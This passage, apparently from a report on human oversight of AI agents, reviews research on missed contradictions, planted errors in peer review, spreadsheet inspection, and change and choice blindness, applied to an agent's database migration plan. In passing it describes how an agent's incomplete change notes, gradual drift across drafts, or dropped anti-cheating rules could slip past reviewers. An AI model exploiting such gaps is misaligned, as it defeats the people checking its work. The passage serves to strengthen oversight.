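Some readers who fail to report a contradiction have resolved or dismissed it. In an earlier study that Baker and Anderson describe, students correctly identified only 38% of the confusing passages in a set of texts. Baker then asked how they had reacted to the rest. Many had made an inference that removed the problem, decided it was too trivial to matter, or given the text a meaning its author did not intend.

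In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) report that many participants who read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements did not notice the contradictions. When these participants later recalled the text, they often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or added an explanation that reconciled them.

Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with the construction-integration model, a standard account of how people understand text. Richter and Singer, in *Discourse updating*, describe how it works:

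1. In the construction stage, the reader extracts the ideas in a sentence and adds whatever they bring to mind, relevant or not. "The turtle ate lettuce" brings up the fact that turtles eat plants, but also that they walk slowly.
2. In the integration stage, activation gathers in the ideas that have the most connections with the others. Ideas with few connections, such as the turtle's speed, fade.
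3. The reader carries a few of the most active ideas forward to the next sentence. The rest go into long-term memory, where a later sentence may or may not call them up again.

The model gives more weight to important statements, which normally helps people follow the gist. Otero and Kintsch reproduced the missed contradictions by exaggerating that weight. In their account, readers who miss a contradiction believe too strongly in their overall interpretation, or in what they thought beforehand, and this belief outweighs a statement that conflicts with it. The simulation shows that this process could produce such errors, but not that it did so in these readers.

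The process would apply readily to a migration plan. Suppose the plan states at the start that the team can always go back to the old server. The backup in step 3, the checks before the switch and the restore in step 17 all support that statement. The nightly clean-up in step 8 is linked only to storage costs, so it is the idea most likely to fade, even though it makes the statement false.

An engineer who does notice step 8 may still explain it away by assuming that the clean-up will spare the migration backup. The assumption is understandable, because plans leave out many obvious details and readers have to fill some of them in. A human colleague who wrote step 8 might well have exempted the backup without mentioning it. But an agent or script that carries out the step as written will delete the file, because the reviewer assumed the exemption without adding it to the plan.

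Readers probably have to hold two ideas in mind at the same time to notice that they conflict. Epstein, Glenberg and Bradley developed this idea in *Coactivation and Comprehension* (1984), a follow-up to the work on the illusion of knowing. Richter and Singer use it to explain why texts that state a misconception and then refute it change more minds than texts that give only the correct view. The refutation brings the two ideas together, so readers are likely to see the conflict. A long plan separates conflicting ideas when it puts eight other steps between a deletion and the restore that needs the deleted file.

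### Slowing down at a contradiction

Since the early 1990s, researchers have mostly studied contradictions by timing how long people take to read each sentence. In the standard example, from Albrecht and O'Brien (1993), Mary orders a cheeseburger. People take longer to read this if the story has described her as a vegetarian than as a lover of junk food. This slowdown, called the consistency effect, also occurs with contradictions about places and times. Richter and Singer mention a story in which Claudia waits for Markus on a railway platform, and readers slow down if Claudia's train was due to arrive after his.

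The effect shows that readers validate what they read, checking new text against earlier text and prior knowledge as they go. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) summarises one account of this process, O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val model. In this model, each sentence first activates related information from earlier in the text or from long-term memory. The reader then links the new information to the activated information. Finally, a check compares the linked ideas by their shared features, much like the partial matching behind the Moses illusion. The check can therefore pass two ideas that fit only roughly.

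All three processes start automatically and run in parallel. Readers move on to the next sentence once the text seems coherent enough, a point O'Brien and Cook call the coherence threshold. The check on the previous sentence may still be running then, which would explain why readers often slow down on the sentence after a contradiction as well as on the contradiction itself.

Under the model, a reviewer might miss the deleted backup in two ways. Step 17 may fail to activate step 8, because the steps use different words or have different purposes. Or it may activate step 8 only weakly, so that the reviewer moves on to step 18 before the check finds a conflict. Readers may also pay less attention to conflicts within a text than to conflicts with what they already know. In *Differentiating Text-Based and Knowledge-Based Validation Processes during Reading*, van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek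 (2021) recorded eye movements and found that readers made shorter and less extensive efforts to repair conflicts with earlier text than conflicts with their own knowledge.

Slower reading does not prove that a text contradicts itself, however. People also slow down when a *former* vegetarian orders a cheeseburger, because they still remember the outdated fact. According to Richter and Singer, the delay disappeared in one study when the story explained the change by saying that Mary had started eating meat on her doctor's advice. An engineer who has read three drafts of a plan may likewise hesitate over a step that conflicts only with the first draft.

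### Overlooking what the reading times reveal

Readers slow down when a sentence contradicts what they have already read. Psychologists call this the consistency effect, and for decades they took it as evidence that readers check texts well. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, asked whether readers become aware of the contradictions that slow them down. In their first experiment, people read at their own pace and slowed down at both the inconsistent sentence and the one after it. In the second, people judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had read, and they accepted almost half of the inconsistent ones.

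Frick and Schüler repeated the second experiment with pictures added as a possible remedy. In a typical story, two elderly men, Henry and Arthur, watch some people playing cards in a park. About 70 words of unrelated material follow, and then Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. Participants first studied an example with the inconsistency marked and explained, then judged whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. Some stories included a drawing, such as one of the card game, above the sentence that mentioned what it showed.

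In the second and third experiments, some participants read a version that mentioned only "a game", so only the drawing showed that the game was cards. The baseline in the last column of the table is the share of target sentences that participants called inconsistent even though the sentences contradicted nothing.

| Experiment | Participants | Missed, conflict in text, no picture | Missed, conflict in text and picture | Missed, conflict in picture only | No conflict, but called inconsistent |
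|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 44% | 42% | not tested | 5% |
| 2 | 276 | 38% | 39% | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 233 | 35% | 32% | 44% | 27% |

The paper's abstract gives a miss rate of 40% or more, but the rate for text conflicts in the last two experiments was slightly lower. A picture of the earlier fact made no reliable difference in any of the three experiments, possibly because the drawings only repeated what the sentence said. A diagram that showed the backup's lifetime and the date of the restore on one timeline would do more than repeat a sentence, but these experiments didn't test that kind of diagram.

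The experiments do suggest a risk in adding pictures to a plan. Participants missed more conflicts between a picture and the text than conflicts within the text. After the second experiment, some said they hadn't known whether the pictures counted, so Frick and Schüler added an example of a picture conflict to the third. Misses of picture conflicts fell from 58% to 44% but were still more common than misses of text conflicts. The true miss rates are probably higher, because when there was no conflict, about a quarter of participants' judgements were still "inconsistent". Those participants may have been objecting that a story about "a game" had never mentioned chess. An agent that updates the text of a plan but leaves an old architecture diagram in place would create a conflict between picture and text.

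The first experiment also shows how much a reviewer's criterion matters. Without pictures, participants caught 56% of the inconsistent sentences and wrongly rejected 5% of the consistent ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. Glenberg and colleagues' one-paragraph texts give the same value, though students caught 79% of the contradictions and raised false alarms on 15% of the sound texts. The texts and scoring differed, so the match is partly luck. But it suggests that Frick and Schüler's participants missed more because they needed to be more suspicious before they would object, rather than because they were worse at telling consistent sentences from inconsistent ones.

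Frick and Schüler point to a likely cause. Nearly all the sentences were consistent, including every sentence in the practice stories, so people may have got into the habit of pressing the "consistent" key. Each participant in the first experiment judged about 310 sentences, 10 of which were deliberately inconsistent. Seven of the 180 participants pressed the same key throughout. Anyone who reviews the work of a fairly reliable agent has a similar job, with many sound steps for every bad one.

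Some participants may have noticed the chess game and decided that the men were playing both chess and cards, but this would explain at most about a quarter of the misses. To test this, Frick and Schüler asked at the end which game the story had mentioned, with "both" as an option. After inconsistent stories, people chose "both" only 9% to 12% of the time, and most chose cards, the game they had read about first. The estimate of a quarter assumes that everyone who chose "both" had accepted the inconsistent sentence.

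### If a conflict registers without reaching awareness

Singer and colleagues conclude that validation can detect an inconsistency without the reader becoming aware of it. An engineer could therefore approve step 17 even after unconsciously detecting its conflict with step 8. Their approval would show only that they had not consciously noticed a problem.

Some of the results have a simpler explanation. Reading times are averages, so if half of the readers notice a contradiction and stop to think about it, the average will rise even if the other half notice nothing. Singer and colleagues measured reading times in one experiment and judgements in another, so their results can't rule this out. Baker and Anderson measured both in the same people and found that students who spent longer on the contradictory sentences were no more likely to identify them afterwards, which counts against this explanation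 to some extent. Frick and Schüler cite other work in which reading times and explicit detection were only weakly related. But reading times for single sentences are noisy, and noise alone can make a relationship look weak. Unconscious detection is therefore plausible, but nobody knows how often it happens.

The evidence gives little reason to expect that reviewers would catch more contradictions if software recorded where they slowed down and prompted them to look again. Slow reading did not predict detection in Baker and Anderson's study, and readers also slow down at outdated facts. In a technical plan, reviewers will also slow down at long commands and unfamiliar names.

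Waiting a moment before deciding might help more, since the check can continue after the reader has moved on. In Frick and Schüler's experiments, people rarely objected to the sentence after the inconsistent one (2% to 8% of the time), which could mean that they were not just noticing the problem late. But participants judged only whether the current sentence was consistent, so someone who realised one sentence too late that the chess game was wrong could not report it. Frick and Schüler suggest testing people again after a delay.

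In their third experiment, Singer and colleagues turned the critical sentences into direct questions. People answered questions about inconsistencies as accurately as questions about consistent facts. The readers in the second experiment therefore probably knew enough to catch the contradictions they accepted, but lacked a prompt to compare the conflicting statements.

A reviewer who is asked whether a plan is consistent has a task like that of the people who missed almost half of the inconsistencies. A question such as "Will the backup from step 3 still exist on day three?" is closer to those in the third experiment. An agent could be required to list what must still be true when each step begins, and the reviewer could check those conditions one by one. This would be harder than answering the questions in the experiment, where people only had to remember a fact from a short story. To answer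 the question about the backup, the reviewer has to find step 8 and work out the dates.

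## Studies of proofreading and of expert review with planted errors

Proofreading and expert review are closer to plan review than answering trivia questions is, because proofreaders and expert reviewers read to find errors. Most proofreading experiments concern single misspelt words. In studies of experts, researchers plant errors in a whole document, such as a research paper or a spreadsheet, and count how many the experts report.

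### Misspellings and wrong words

Some misspellings produce a string of letters that isn't a word, such as "trcak" for "track". Others produce a real word that the writer didn't intend, such as "trial" for "trail". Proofreaders catch more of the nonwords. To explain why, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, divide reading into five processes:

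1. Deciding whether a string of letters is a word at all.
2. Establishing exactly which letters it contains.
3. Retrieving the word's meaning and grammar.
4. Combining the word with its neighbours into phrases and a sentence.
5. Checking whether the word fits the rest of the sentence.

The first two are enough to reject "trcak". But "trial" passes the first, and readers will catch it only if they also work out what it means and whether it belongs in the sentence. Similarly, the mistyped command `delte` is wrong in any plan, but the badly timed clean-up in step 8 of the database plan is wrong only because of what other steps do.

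Some nonwords are hard to catch too. Earlier research that Schotter and colleagues review found that people miss "grean" for "green" more often than "sleat" for "sleet", apparently because they easily mistake a misspelled common word for the correct one. Wrong words are hardest to catch when they sound like the right word, so more readers miss "mail" for "male" than "mile" for "male".

### Reading for a particular kind of error

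Schotter and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 48 people in each of two experiments. Participants read 90 sentences for meaning and then proofread 90 others, 30 of which contained an error. In the first experiment, all the errors were nonwords, as in "The runners trained for the marathon on the trcak behind the high school." In the second, they were real words that were wrong in the sentence, with "trial" in place of "trcak", and participants knew to look for errors that a spell checker would miss. After each wrong answer, the screen showed "INCORRECT!" for three seconds.

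| | Looking for nonwords | Looking for wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 89% | 81% |
| Sound sentences rejected | 2% | 3% to 4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.05 | 2.53 |
| Words per minute, reading for meaning → proofreading | 327 → 299 | 304 → 226 |
| Time on the key word, correct → erroneous | 0.26 → 0.51 seconds | 0.27 → 0.71 seconds |

People looking for wrong words slowed down by about a quarter and still caught fewer errors. But they did much better than people do with the Moses illusion, where d′ was about 1. They had feedback on every sentence, and everything they needed was on one line.

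The researchers were mainly interested in how people read correct words. People normally look slightly longer at rare words ("alloy" rather than "metal") and at unexpected ones (a gardener who pulls up "roses" rather than "weeds"). When participants looked for nonwords, the extra time on rare words rose from 14 to 45 milliseconds, but the extra time on unexpected words hardly changed. When they looked for wrong words, the extra time on unexpected words rose from 21 to 75 milliseconds, counting rereading. Schotter and colleagues conclude that proofreaders adapt their reading to the errors they expect, rather than just reading everything more carefully. The main evidence is the nonword experiment, because in the wrong-word experiment both effects grew, as they would if people had simply become more careful.

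A reviewer who expects typing mistakes and wrong file paths may therefore read a plan in a way suited to finding those errors, without comparing its steps. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments looked for one kind of error and encountered the other.

The effect of unexpected words grew reliably only when the measure included rereading. Schotter and colleagues suggest that people waited to see the rest of the sentence before judging a doubtful word, since "trial" would have been fine if the next word had been "course". Waiting is easy when the missing context is a few words away, but a reviewer of the database plan would have to withhold judgment on step 8 for eight more steps.

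### Checking a text one helped to write

Many people who approve an agent's plan helped write it, by setting the goal and asking for changes to earlier drafts. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The generation effect in reading and proofreading*, found that it is harder to proofread one's own writing than someone else's.

Familiarity can't fully explain why writers miss errors in their own text. In *Proofreading Familiar Text* (1983), Levy found that people caught more misspellings in a passage they had already read. Those readers had seen a correct version, so they knew what should be on the page. Writers, however, know what they meant to say and can read that meaning into a sentence that doesn't express it. Writing a text also makes it feel more familiar than studying it does, which may strengthen the writer's expectations.

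Suppose an engineer tells the agent early on that the nightly clean-up must not delete the migration backup. The agent agrees but leaves the exemption out of the plan. The engineer reads step 8, remembers the exemption and moves on. A colleague who hasn't seen that conversation is more likely to ask which backups the job deletes.

The engineer who co-wrote the plan, however, is better placed to notice dropped requirements. If the third draft no longer has the rule about the billing tables, the engineer may notice because they asked for it, but the colleague never knew it existed. A team with both reviewers could therefore have the engineer compare the plan with what they asked for, and have the colleague work out what the plan would do. The experiments behind this suggestion used errors in ordinary prose, so it needs testing on plans.

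### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Scientific journals ask experts to judge whether a paper's methods and results support its conclusions. Like plan reviewers, these experts have to connect distant parts of a long technical document.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent a fictitious paper to all 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The fictitious paper described a trial in which the drug propranolol appeared to relieve migraine, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The journal received 203 reviews, 199 of which included a recommendation.

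| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors reported | Minor errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. As with the conflict between steps 8 and 17, a reader has to compare two parts of the document to see this error.

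The 199 reviewers detected about 34% of the major errors on average, and 32% of reviewers noticed the unsupported conclusion, so they missed it about as often as the average major error. They reported even fewer of the minor errors, about 23%, though they may have seen some and thought them too trivial to mention. These figures don't support the idea, which the proofreading results might suggest, that experts catch surface errors and miss errors of overall logic. Detection must also depend on how plainly a conclusion conflicts with the results, and the fictitious paper offers only one example.

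A larger study at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, gave similar results. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed reviews by 607 people who received the same three papers. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Individuals varied a good deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper.

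Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns its participants to groups. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors that concern the context of a study. Biased randomisation may be easier to catch because it is a named textbook fault that an expert can recognise from a few lines of the methods section. For the same reason, reviewers may find it easier to fault a plan that switches off a firewall than one with badly timed backups.

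### Faults that reviewers see but do not report

Planted-error studies count the errors reviewers report, which may be fewer than those they notice. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, a scientist who had unknowingly reviewed a doctored paper for the *BMJ* recalled telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller account. The journal's former editor later said that none of the 300 reviewers in that test had spotted more than five of the eight planted errors.

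This objection applies mainly to reviewers who reject a paper, since they may stop looking after finding a few fatal flaws. Reviewers who recommend acceptance have no such reason to stop, yet in Baxt and colleagues' study they reported only 17% of the major errors. Early stopping therefore can't explain the most important misses, which are those by reviewers who would accept a flawed paper.

An incomplete list of errors also does more harm in plan review than at a journal. Once a journal has rejected a bad paper, the errors its reviewers missed matter little to that journal. But an agent whose plan comes back with three objections will fix those three and resubmit it, and the reviewer, seeing every objection answered, may approve a plan that still contains the other faults.

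Reviewers who object often do not necessarily find the most flaws. Callaham and colleagues (1998) compared editors' ratings of reviewers with the reviewers' performance on a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones, but how often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a poor predictor of their ability to find flaws. A team that judged its engineers by how many plans they rejected could likewise mistake a strict criterion for good sensitivity.

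### What training changed

The *BMJ* papers came from a randomised trial of reviewer training, which Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) describe in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. One group attended a full-day workshop, a second received a self-taught package, and a third had no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a clinical trial. Everyone reviewed the first paper before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later.

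| | Workshop | Self-taught | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.96 | 3.14 | 2.13 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 84% | 92% | 76% |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 3.18 | 3.37 | 2.71 |

Trained reviewers found almost one more error in the second paper than untrained ones, but they still missed about two-thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the difference was no longer reliable after adjustment for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more, perhaps through practice, and not because the trained group got worse. However, some reviewers dropped out between papers, and those who left had found fewer errors at the start.

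All three papers were bad enough to reject, so the trial could not measure how often reviewers wrongly rejected good ones. The higher rejection rate among self-taught reviewers could reflect better judgement or a lower threshold for objecting. Being more suspicious would not by itself have helped them name a particular planted error, which suggests that they learned something. But lessons on what editors want may also have led them to report faults they would otherwise have left out.

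The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers belonged to a study. Schroter and colleagues point out that this could have made them either less careful or more so. Some reviewers searched the literature and found the original articles. Of these, some assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them and looked harder. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, reports that reviews in this trial took an average of 117 minutes with training and 109 without, so haste alone does not explain the missed errors.

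Evidence from other trials is no more encouraging. The same meta-analysis pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve the quality of reviews, though results differed widely between trials. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. These findings don't rule out a benefit from longer courses, but a day's instruction in spotting incoherent plans probably wouldn't fix most of the problem.

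### Contradictions that nobody planted

Medical researchers have also studied accidental contradictions in trial reports, which they call discrepancies. These are statements or figures that cannot all be true, such as different averages for the same measurement in the abstract and the results section. Readers can find many of them without medical knowledge by comparing one part of the report with another. A discrepancy therefore resembles a conflict between two steps of a plan more closely than a weak research method does.

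In *Difficulty in Detecting Discrepancies in a Clinical Trial Report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search one published report for discrepancies. The readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies, and most found none. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* repeats the 95% figure from an editorial on the weaknesses of peer review. People did far better with short contradictory stories, where they caught about half or more. The volunteers may not have tried very hard, and with 39 discrepancies to find, even a diligent reader could have stopped early, though that can't explain why most people found nothing.

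A reviewer who misses a discrepancy may miss a sign of more serious problems. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones. Scientists who didn't know which reports had been retracted found 348 discrepancies in the retracted group and 131 in the other. The typical retracted report had four discrepancies, while the typical unretracted report had none. If the same holds for agents' plans, a reviewer who finds one conflict should search the rest of the plan before asking the agent to fix it.

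### Spreadsheets

Each formula in a spreadsheet may look reasonable even when the total is wrong. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) describes an experiment in which 60 information systems students searched for errors in a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Panko discouraged them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors, somewhat more than the half that he says elsewhere people typically catch when inspecting program code.

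Panko and Halverson sorted spreadsheet errors into three kinds. Mechanical errors are slips such as typing a wrong number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell, logic errors are formulas that use a mistaken method, and omissions are things the builder left out. Campbell (2008), summarising Panko's research for actuaries, says people are least likely to find omissions and logic errors. An omission, like the missing restore test in the database plan, gives the inspector nothing to look at. Campbell adds that people rarely discover errors in their own thinking, which is where logic errors come from. An engineer who gave the agent a mistaken idea would therefore have trouble spotting the mistake when reviewing the plan built on it.

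Lack of subject knowledge can make logic errors look harder than they are. Panko and Halverson found high rates of what they called Cassandra errors, which are hard to prove wrong even after someone points them out. Panko thought the participants' weak grasp of accounting was almost certainly part of the reason, and designed a new problem that needed very little specialist knowledge. An engineer who knows the database well should have less trouble with this kind of error than the students had with accounts. The conflict between steps 8 and 17, by contrast, is hard to notice, but anyone who hears the dates will accept it at once.

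In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), Panko recommends that people inspect the logic of each module, or self-contained part, of a spreadsheet, and considers this method practical and effective. But reviewers who inspected a plan this way could approve both the section on storage costs and the section on recovery, because the deleted backup is not a fault in either section alone.

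The detection rates in all the planted-error studies depend on which errors the researchers chose. Baxt and colleagues' reviewers might have detected a much larger share of the errors if all of them had been textbook faults. Spreadsheet researchers also had little evidence to guide their choice. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) observed that researchers knew relatively little about which types of error occur in working spreadsheets or how people detect them.

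*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) avoided the problem by using natural errors, which people had made by accident while building spreadsheets. An earlier paper on this approach (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reported that human inspectors found natural errors about as often as inspectors in other studies had found planted ones. This makes it less likely that planting caused the low detection rates. Two error-checking programs were almost useless on the same spreadsheets. These results leave open how well reviewers would find an agent's natural errors, which may differ from the ones people make.

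## Experiments on change blindness and inattentional blindness

In the experiments described so far, readers and reviewers saw only one version of a text. An agent's plan usually goes through several drafts, so its reviewer also has to notice what has changed. Psychologists have studied this task with pictures, films and live conversations. People often miss a change between two views when something hides or interrupts the moment it happens. This is called change blindness. Rensink (2000) distinguishes it from inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because they are attending to something else.

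### Hiding the moment of change

A sudden change in part of a scene normally produces a flicker of movement that draws attention to the spot. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, masked this signal by inserting a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds between pictures. They showed a photograph twice and then an altered version twice, each time for 240 milliseconds, and repeated the cycle for up to a minute. Because the whole picture reappeared after each blank, there was movement everywhere, and it did not draw attention to the change.

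The ten people in each experiment knew that something would change and pressed a key when they saw it. Five other people had described the scenes beforehand. An object was of central interest if at least three of them mentioned it, and background if none did. On average, people needed 10.9 seconds to find a change in the background and 4.7 seconds to find one in something of central interest. For example, they took 10.4 seconds to notice that a railing had moved, but 2.6 seconds to notice that a helicopter had moved about as far. Some changes took more than 50 seconds to find. Without the blank screens, people found changes in 0.9 seconds on average.

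Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. Showing each picture for longer made little difference, so people were not missing changes just because they lacked time to memorise the picture. People found the change much faster when they were told beforehand which object would change, so the flicker had not made objects hard to see. Naming the wrong object didn't help. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people see a change only while they are attending to the thing that changes. Without movement to guide them, they look at the interesting parts first and then search the rest item by item.

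Suppose a reviewer reads a draft of the database plan on Monday and a revised draft on Wednesday. The nightly job in step 8 deletes backups after 30 days in the first draft and after one day in the second. The reviewer will probably look first at the switch to the new server, because that is what the plan is about. How long backups are kept is more of a background detail, like the railing, so the reviewer may miss that change.

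An agent's note on what it has changed is like the word people saw before each picture. If the note mentions a new switch date but leaves out the change to the backups in step 8, it won't help the reviewer find that change. It may even do harm, because a reviewer who has found the change the note mentions may stop looking, whereas people in the experiment knew they hadn't yet found the change.

Changes can be hard to find even without a blank screen. *Change blindness*, a 1997 review by Simons and Levin, describes experiments in which a few shapes flashed up elsewhere in the picture at the moment of change, like mud hitting a windscreen. The shapes didn't cover the change, but people still needed time and effort to find it, though less than with blank screens. An agent that renames headings and reorders paragraphs while reducing how long a backup is kept might distract a reviewer in a similar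 way.

### Films and conversations

Film makers have long relied on most audiences not looking for changes. In *Ace Ventura: When Nature Calls*, all the pieces on a chess board disappear between one shot and the next. For *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures* (1997), Levin and Simons made short films with deliberate errors of this kind. In some, a different person replaced the only actor when the camera angle changed. Of 40 viewers, 67% didn't notice, although they could describe what the actor had done. Viewers who knew to look for changes had little trouble noticing them.

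Simons and Levin then tried the same thing in a real conversation. An experimenter with a map asked pedestrians on a university campus for directions. During each conversation, two people carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and one of the carriers changed places with the experimenter behind it. The new man held an identical map but had different clothes and a different voice. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change.

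All seven who noticed the switch were students of about the same age as the experimenters, while those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that the older people had registered the man only as a student asking the way. They repeated the experiment with both men dressed as construction workers, and only 4 of 12 students noticed. One who missed the switch said she had simply seen a construction worker. These groups are too small to give reliable rates, but the pedestrians were looking at and talking to the man who was replaced, so paying attention to an object is not always enough to notice that it has changed.

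A reviewer may likewise remember step 8 only as "the nightly clean-up" and accept any later version that fits the description. The reviewer would probably notice a larger change. Simons and Levin remark that viewers would certainly notice if a skunk replaced the actor, and nobody in the trivia experiments accepted a question that put Nixon on the ark. But a clean-up after one day still fits the reviewer's description, so the reviewer may miss the change even though it ruins the plan.

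### Changes that happen gradually

*Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) tested whether people miss a change that happens slowly in full view. One group watched 12-second films in which one photograph dissolved into an altered version, looked for the change, and then clicked where they thought it was. A second group saw the original for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered picture. A third group saw a single picture and guessed what the experimenters might change. The table shows how often each group picked the right place, and the result of an earlier check in which the pictures changed instantly.

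| What changed | Instant | Gradual | Across a blank screen | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object appeared or disappeared | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| An object changed colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

The difference between gradual and interrupted changes was reliable only for colour, and barely so. The figures also include lucky guesses. If participants guessed as well as the third group whenever they missed a change, they noticed only about 14% of the gradual colour changes. Larger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones.

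Simons and colleagues suggest that people expect a visible change to catch their eye, so they don't try to memorise the picture, but that they make more effort when they know a blank screen is coming. One woman in a pilot study decided on her own to study the start of each film, close her eyes until the end, and compare the last picture with her memory of the first.

An agent's goal can drift in a similar way. Suppose successive drafts of a plan cut how long backups are kept from 30 days to 14, then 7, then 3, then 1, each time with a reasonable remark about storage costs. A reviewer who compares each draft with the one before sees four modest savings, and would have to compare the latest draft with the first approved one, as the woman did with the pictures, to see that backups now last one day instead of 30. The rules against cheating that Salle and colleagues tracked also disappeared gradually,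 as one summary replaced another.

The films are an imperfect analogy for successive drafts, because reviewers receive drafts as separate documents, while the films stayed on screen throughout. Research on gradual change is also scarce compared with research on interrupted change, according to *A novel semi automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*.

### How well people expect to do

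People greatly overestimate how many of these changes they would notice. Levin and colleagues (2000) asked people about changes from the film and conversation experiments. Those people expected to detect 83% of changes that only 11% of the original participants had detected. Psychologists call this error "change blindness blindness".

The overconfidence seems to concern changes that people aren't looking for. In *Change blindness blindness*, Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007) showed people pictures of rooms in which one object turned into another during a fifth-of-a-second blank. One group knew that something would change. The other group had no warning and was searching for a pair of glasses that wasn't there. Each person in the second group had only one trial, because after that they would have expected a change.

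| Objects in the picture | Noticed when looking for a change | Noticed when not expecting one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 65% |
| 7 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |

Other participants saw the same changes marked with arrows and judged whether they would have noticed them without the arrows. When they imagined looking for a change, they predicted success 71% of the time, slightly less than the 78% that people achieved. When they imagined not expecting a change, they predicted success 68% of the time, but only 38% of people succeeded. Beck and colleagues compare that 38% with the 83% of people who predicted success on most of their trials. The average prediction of 68% is a fairer comparison, and it still leaves a gap of 30 percentage points. Telling new participants about the search for glasses hardly affected their predictions.

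A reviewer who knows that the agent has revised the plan is like the first group, while one who thinks they are signing off on the plan they read yesterday is closer to the second. A manager who insists after an accident that any competent engineer would have noticed the new backup period already knows what changed, like a participant making a prediction with the arrows already drawn. Beck and colleagues mention the 1992 crash of an airliner near Strasbourg, which other researchers attributed to the pilot's failure to notice a change of mode on the flight computer's display.

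### Looking for one thing and missing another

Inattentional blindness doesn't require a change. In the best-known experiment, people watch a film and count the passes between basketball players, and about half of them miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the game.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts are better at noticing unexpected objects when working in their own field. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists still did better than a group of people without medical training, none of whom noticed the gorilla.

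*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used a scan showing a large breast tumour to address the objection that radiologists were right to ignore a gorilla in a lung because it is not a medical finding. When 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules, 66% missed the tumour. When another 30 looked for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. More experienced radiologists were no more likely to find it.

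An engineer who reviews the database plan for security holes has a similarly narrow task. They may read step 8, see that the clean-up job has the right permissions, and move on without asking what it deletes. The proofreading experiments suggested that readers adapt to the errors they expect, but didn't include a different kind of error. The radiologists did encounter one, and most of them missed it. The second experiment also suggests having at least one reviewer look for anything that would stop the plan from working, though that reviewer might then miss more of the security holes.

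### Defending a choice one did not make

An agent sometimes delivers something other than what the user asked for, and experiments on choice blindness suggest that the user may not notice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead.

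People noticed 13% of the switches at the time. Including people who said later that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People who missed a switch explained why they preferred a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. When the researchers described such an experiment to people who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have noticed the switch.

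The same team repeated the finding outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), shoppers chose between two jams or two teas and then sampled their choice again. When the researchers secretly swapped it for the other option, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the time overall, and no more than half the time even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed two moral statements that people had just rated, then asked them to read their answers aloud and explain them. Of 160 people, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement. Another team, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, found the effect in eyewitnesses who had picked a face from a set of photographs.

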